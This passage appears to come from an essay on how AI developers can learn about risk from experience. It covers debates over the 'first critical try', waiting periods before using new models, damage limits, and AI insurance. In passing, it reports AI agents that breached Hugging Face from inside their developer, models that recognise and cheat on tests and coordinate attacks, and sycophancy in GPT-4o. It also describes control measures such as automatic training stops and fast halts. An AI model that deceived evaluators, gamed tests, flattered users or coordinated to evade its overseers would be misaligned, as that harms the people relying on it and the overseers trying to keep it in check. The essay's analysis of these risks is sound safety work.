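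ChatGPT's billion users don't refute this, because most of them use it for writing, guidance and information, which doesn't require depending on it for anything critical. Robotaxis fit the argument well, since they took more than ten years to go from a small test fleet to a service in several cities. The Hugging Face incident fits it badly because the agents caused the breach from inside the company that had built them, before any bank or hospital had a chance to adopt them slowly. A developer can use a new model the day it finishes training, and many people now expect the most serious risks to come from the developer's own use.

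Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that at some point developers will no longer be able to learn from their mistakes, because an AI system above a certain level of ability could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. Developers would therefore have to succeed on the "first critical try". He thinks practice on weaker systems would not be enough, because some problems don't occur in them. For example, a model too weak to attempt deception gives developers no practice at detecting it.

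The first part of this is hard to dispute, since nobody learns from a failure that kills everyone. Under Bishop and colleagues' method, a clean record would also be little help. Suppose the next stage will be as long as the record so far, and the assessor will accept only a one in a million chance of disaster. With k set to 1 in the formula, the assessor's doubt before any use can be at most four in a million. The record has made the requirement only four times easier to meet, so nearly all the confidence has to come from understanding the system.

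Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that developers must get the first critical try right, but argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can study weaker systems, try to produce the dangerous behaviour on purpose and find out which remedies work.

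Events since then favour Christiano on one point, that researchers can study some of the worrying behaviour while its consequences are still limited. Models that are far from able to kill everyone already recognise tests, cheat on them and organise attacks together. But researchers can't tell which problems have not appeared yet, and remedies may stop working in a more capable model, much as Ariane 4's software failed on the faster Ariane 5. The people making the decisions also have to learn what others have found. In May 2026 some OpenAI staff had seen agents using the message board, yet the July tests went ahead.

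John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, worries that trial and error can fail even without a sudden catastrophe. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) points out that people can correct only the problems they notice. In one example, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to build at home. The generator works perfectly, so its owner puts the plans online without thinking to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Training on human approval can make this worse, because it rewards a model for answers whose faults people don't notice.

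OpenAI's flattering update is a mild case of this. People noticed the flattery because it was so heavy, and a subtler version might have stayed in place. Rofecoxib is closer to what Wentworth describes, but researchers found the harm by comparing people who took the drug with people who didn't. A developer that suspects a hidden problem can make the same kind of comparison by keeping some users on the old version for longer, since more use of the new version alone might never reveal the problem.

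### What a waiting period can reveal

Developers could move more slowly to allow more time for learning. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five principles for a law. One is a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one.

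Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The main purpose is to prevent AI from accelerating its own improvement to the point where nobody can control it, but a wait also gives people time to find problems with the new model.

How much they can discover depends on how often the necessary conditions arise. If a condition arises at random λ times a year on average, the chance that it arises at least once in a wait of t years is

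1 − e^(−λt)

For a condition that arises once a year, a 60-day wait gives 1 − e^(−60/365), or about 15 percent.

| How often the condition arises | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 86 percent | over 99 percent | over 99 percent |
| Once a month | 37 percent | 86 percent | 95 percent |
| Once a year | 4 percent | 15 percent | 22 percent |
| Once in ten years | 0.4 percent | 1.6 percent | 2.4 percent |

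Waiting two or three months would therefore reveal most problems that depend on monthly conditions but miss most that depend on yearly ones. A 95 percent chance of meeting a yearly condition would require waiting three years, longer than most models stay in service.

Failures that need a combination of conditions are much less likely to appear early than failures with a single cause. Suppose a failure needs two unrelated conditions at the same time, and each arises once a year and lasts a week. They will overlap about once in 26 years, so the chance of seeing the failure within 90 days is a little under 1 percent. Adding users doesn't raise that chance if the conditions affect everyone at once, as a bank run or a city-wide power cut does.

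Past failures suggest which problems a wait of a given length would have caught. The flattery in GPT-4o was obvious within days, and OpenAI found the agents' attack on Hugging Face after eight days, so even a 14-day wait might have been enough for failures like these. A 90-day wait would probably have missed the extra heart attacks from rofecoxib, which took about 18 months to show up in the decisive trial, and the weakening of ChatGPT's safeguards, which took years to become public.

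Another problem is that people may not use the model during the wait to improve its successors, which is the use that the rule is meant to make safer. They may use it for many other things, but experience with answering customers or writing ordinary software is weak evidence of how the model will behave when it designs its own replacement. Anthropic's version of the rule partly avoids this problem. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that safety and security staff can use the new model from the start, and some of their work must resemble the research that the rule delays.

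Delaying a new model can also be useful even if the delay reveals nothing about the model. Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the meantime it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety work, in addition to dozens who moved earlier. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI slowed its own development in August, after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that a coming model might have dangerous hacking abilities.

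Delay deprives people of a better model, and it can reduce safety if the older model that stays in service makes more mistakes. It also sets back the company that waits. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be why Anthropic's own wait is so much shorter than the one Amodei wants for everybody. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 fourteen weeks after GPT-5, and at that pace a 90-day wait would take up nearly the whole interval between models.

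A rule for all companies would remove much of the disadvantage. A 2026 statement on the New York State Assembly's website calls for the leading AI laboratories to negotiate a shared framework for pacing that third parties could verify. Amodei prefers a law, but rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That argument also applies somewhat to a 90-day wait, because a country that ignored the rule would gain a few months each time. The case for the rule therefore depends on how large the lead is and how companies use the time.

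### Limits that work whatever goes wrong

A developer can limit how much damage a system can do without knowing how it will fail. Suppose a shop lets its chatbot pay out no more than $2,000 in refunds a day, and the manager checks the payments once a week. The shop can lose at most $14,000 before the manager looks, whether the cause is a slow payment system, a clever thief or something nobody has thought of. The shop can calculate this without estimating any probability. Checking every day would cut the figure to $2,000.

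Keeping systems apart limits how far a failure spreads. If a robotaxi company gives new software to one-tenth of its cars and waits before updating the rest, a fault in the update can strand only those cars. But separate systems often share something, as OpenAI's sandboxes did, so engineers have to check for a shared password, network or supplier.

OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and stops training automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Agents can't do much in that time; in the first three hours of the July message board, they posted an average of about four messages every 35 seconds. But somebody has to give the order, which took eight days in July. The automatic stop may prove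 more useful because it doesn't depend on anyone understanding what the agents are doing.

Developers can also make actions reversible. A shop can hold each refund for a day, and an agent can move files to a folder for a month before deleting them. These delays turn some accidents into near misses if someone checks in time. They can't help once an agent has sent secrets to a stranger or a user has followed its advice. Developers should be much quicker to require a person's approval for irreversible actions than for ones the agent can undo.

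Staff need time to give those approvals. Waymo's backlog in the San Francisco power cut shows why a developer should plan for the worst hour. Suppose each car normally sends one request for help an hour but three in a blackout, and the company's staff can answer 600 requests an hour. They could support 600 cars on an average day but only 200 in a blackout, so the company should stop at 200 until it has hired more staff or found a safe way for cars to wait. Staff with time to spare are also more likely to read a request properly before approving it.

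Each of these measures makes the system slower, more expensive or less useful, so companies tend to relax them after a period without incidents. They also work much better on what a system does than on what it tells people. A chatbot with no authority to act can still encourage someone to do something dangerous. A crude limit can help even in these cases, and a company can impose one before it fully understands the problem. Microsoft did this when it restricted Bing conversations to five questions after finding that the chatbot misbehaved in long ones.

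### Insurance without a loss history

An insurer has to price the risk of failure, which is difficult when hardly any failures have happened. Suppose it has covered 300 companies' AI agents for a year without a claim. By the zero-failure bound, up to 1 percent of such policies could still lead to a claim each year. If an average claim costs $1 million, the expected claims cost per policy is anywhere from almost nothing to $10,000 a year.

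Insurers are used to that kind of uncertainty and can charge extra for it, but losses with a shared cause are harder for them to handle. If all 300 companies use the same model, one bad update could produce 300 claims and $300 million in losses in a week. Insuring more users of that model would only increase the potential loss. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI mishap that caused 10,000 losses at once.

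Some insurers have responded by seeking to exclude the risk. The same newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026.

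Other insurers cover risks narrow enough to measure. Since 2018, the German company Munich Re has insured AI developers and their customers against a model performing worse than promised, after running its own tests on the model. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling similar cover through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. One of its policies might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent. The insurer can price this cover from tests and a fairly short record because the mistakes involved are frequent. The policy would be little use to a company whose AI agent had broken into someone else's computers.

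Bishop and colleagues suggest that insurers could use their method to set premiums, since it gives the probability of operating for a limited period without an accident. An insurer could cover an AI agent for three months, then renew the policy on better terms if nothing went wrong. The insurer would still need some prior confidence in the agent, and would have to work out separately how many customers one fault could affect.

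The nuclear industry had the same difficulty in the 1950s, when insurers had almost no experience of commercial reactors. Together they could offer $60 million of cover per plant, a record at the time but far less than a bad accident might cost. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US government promised up to $500 million more and capped the industry's liability at the combined amount. The insurers put much of each premium into a reserve, and after ten years they returned to the plants any of that money not spent on claims.
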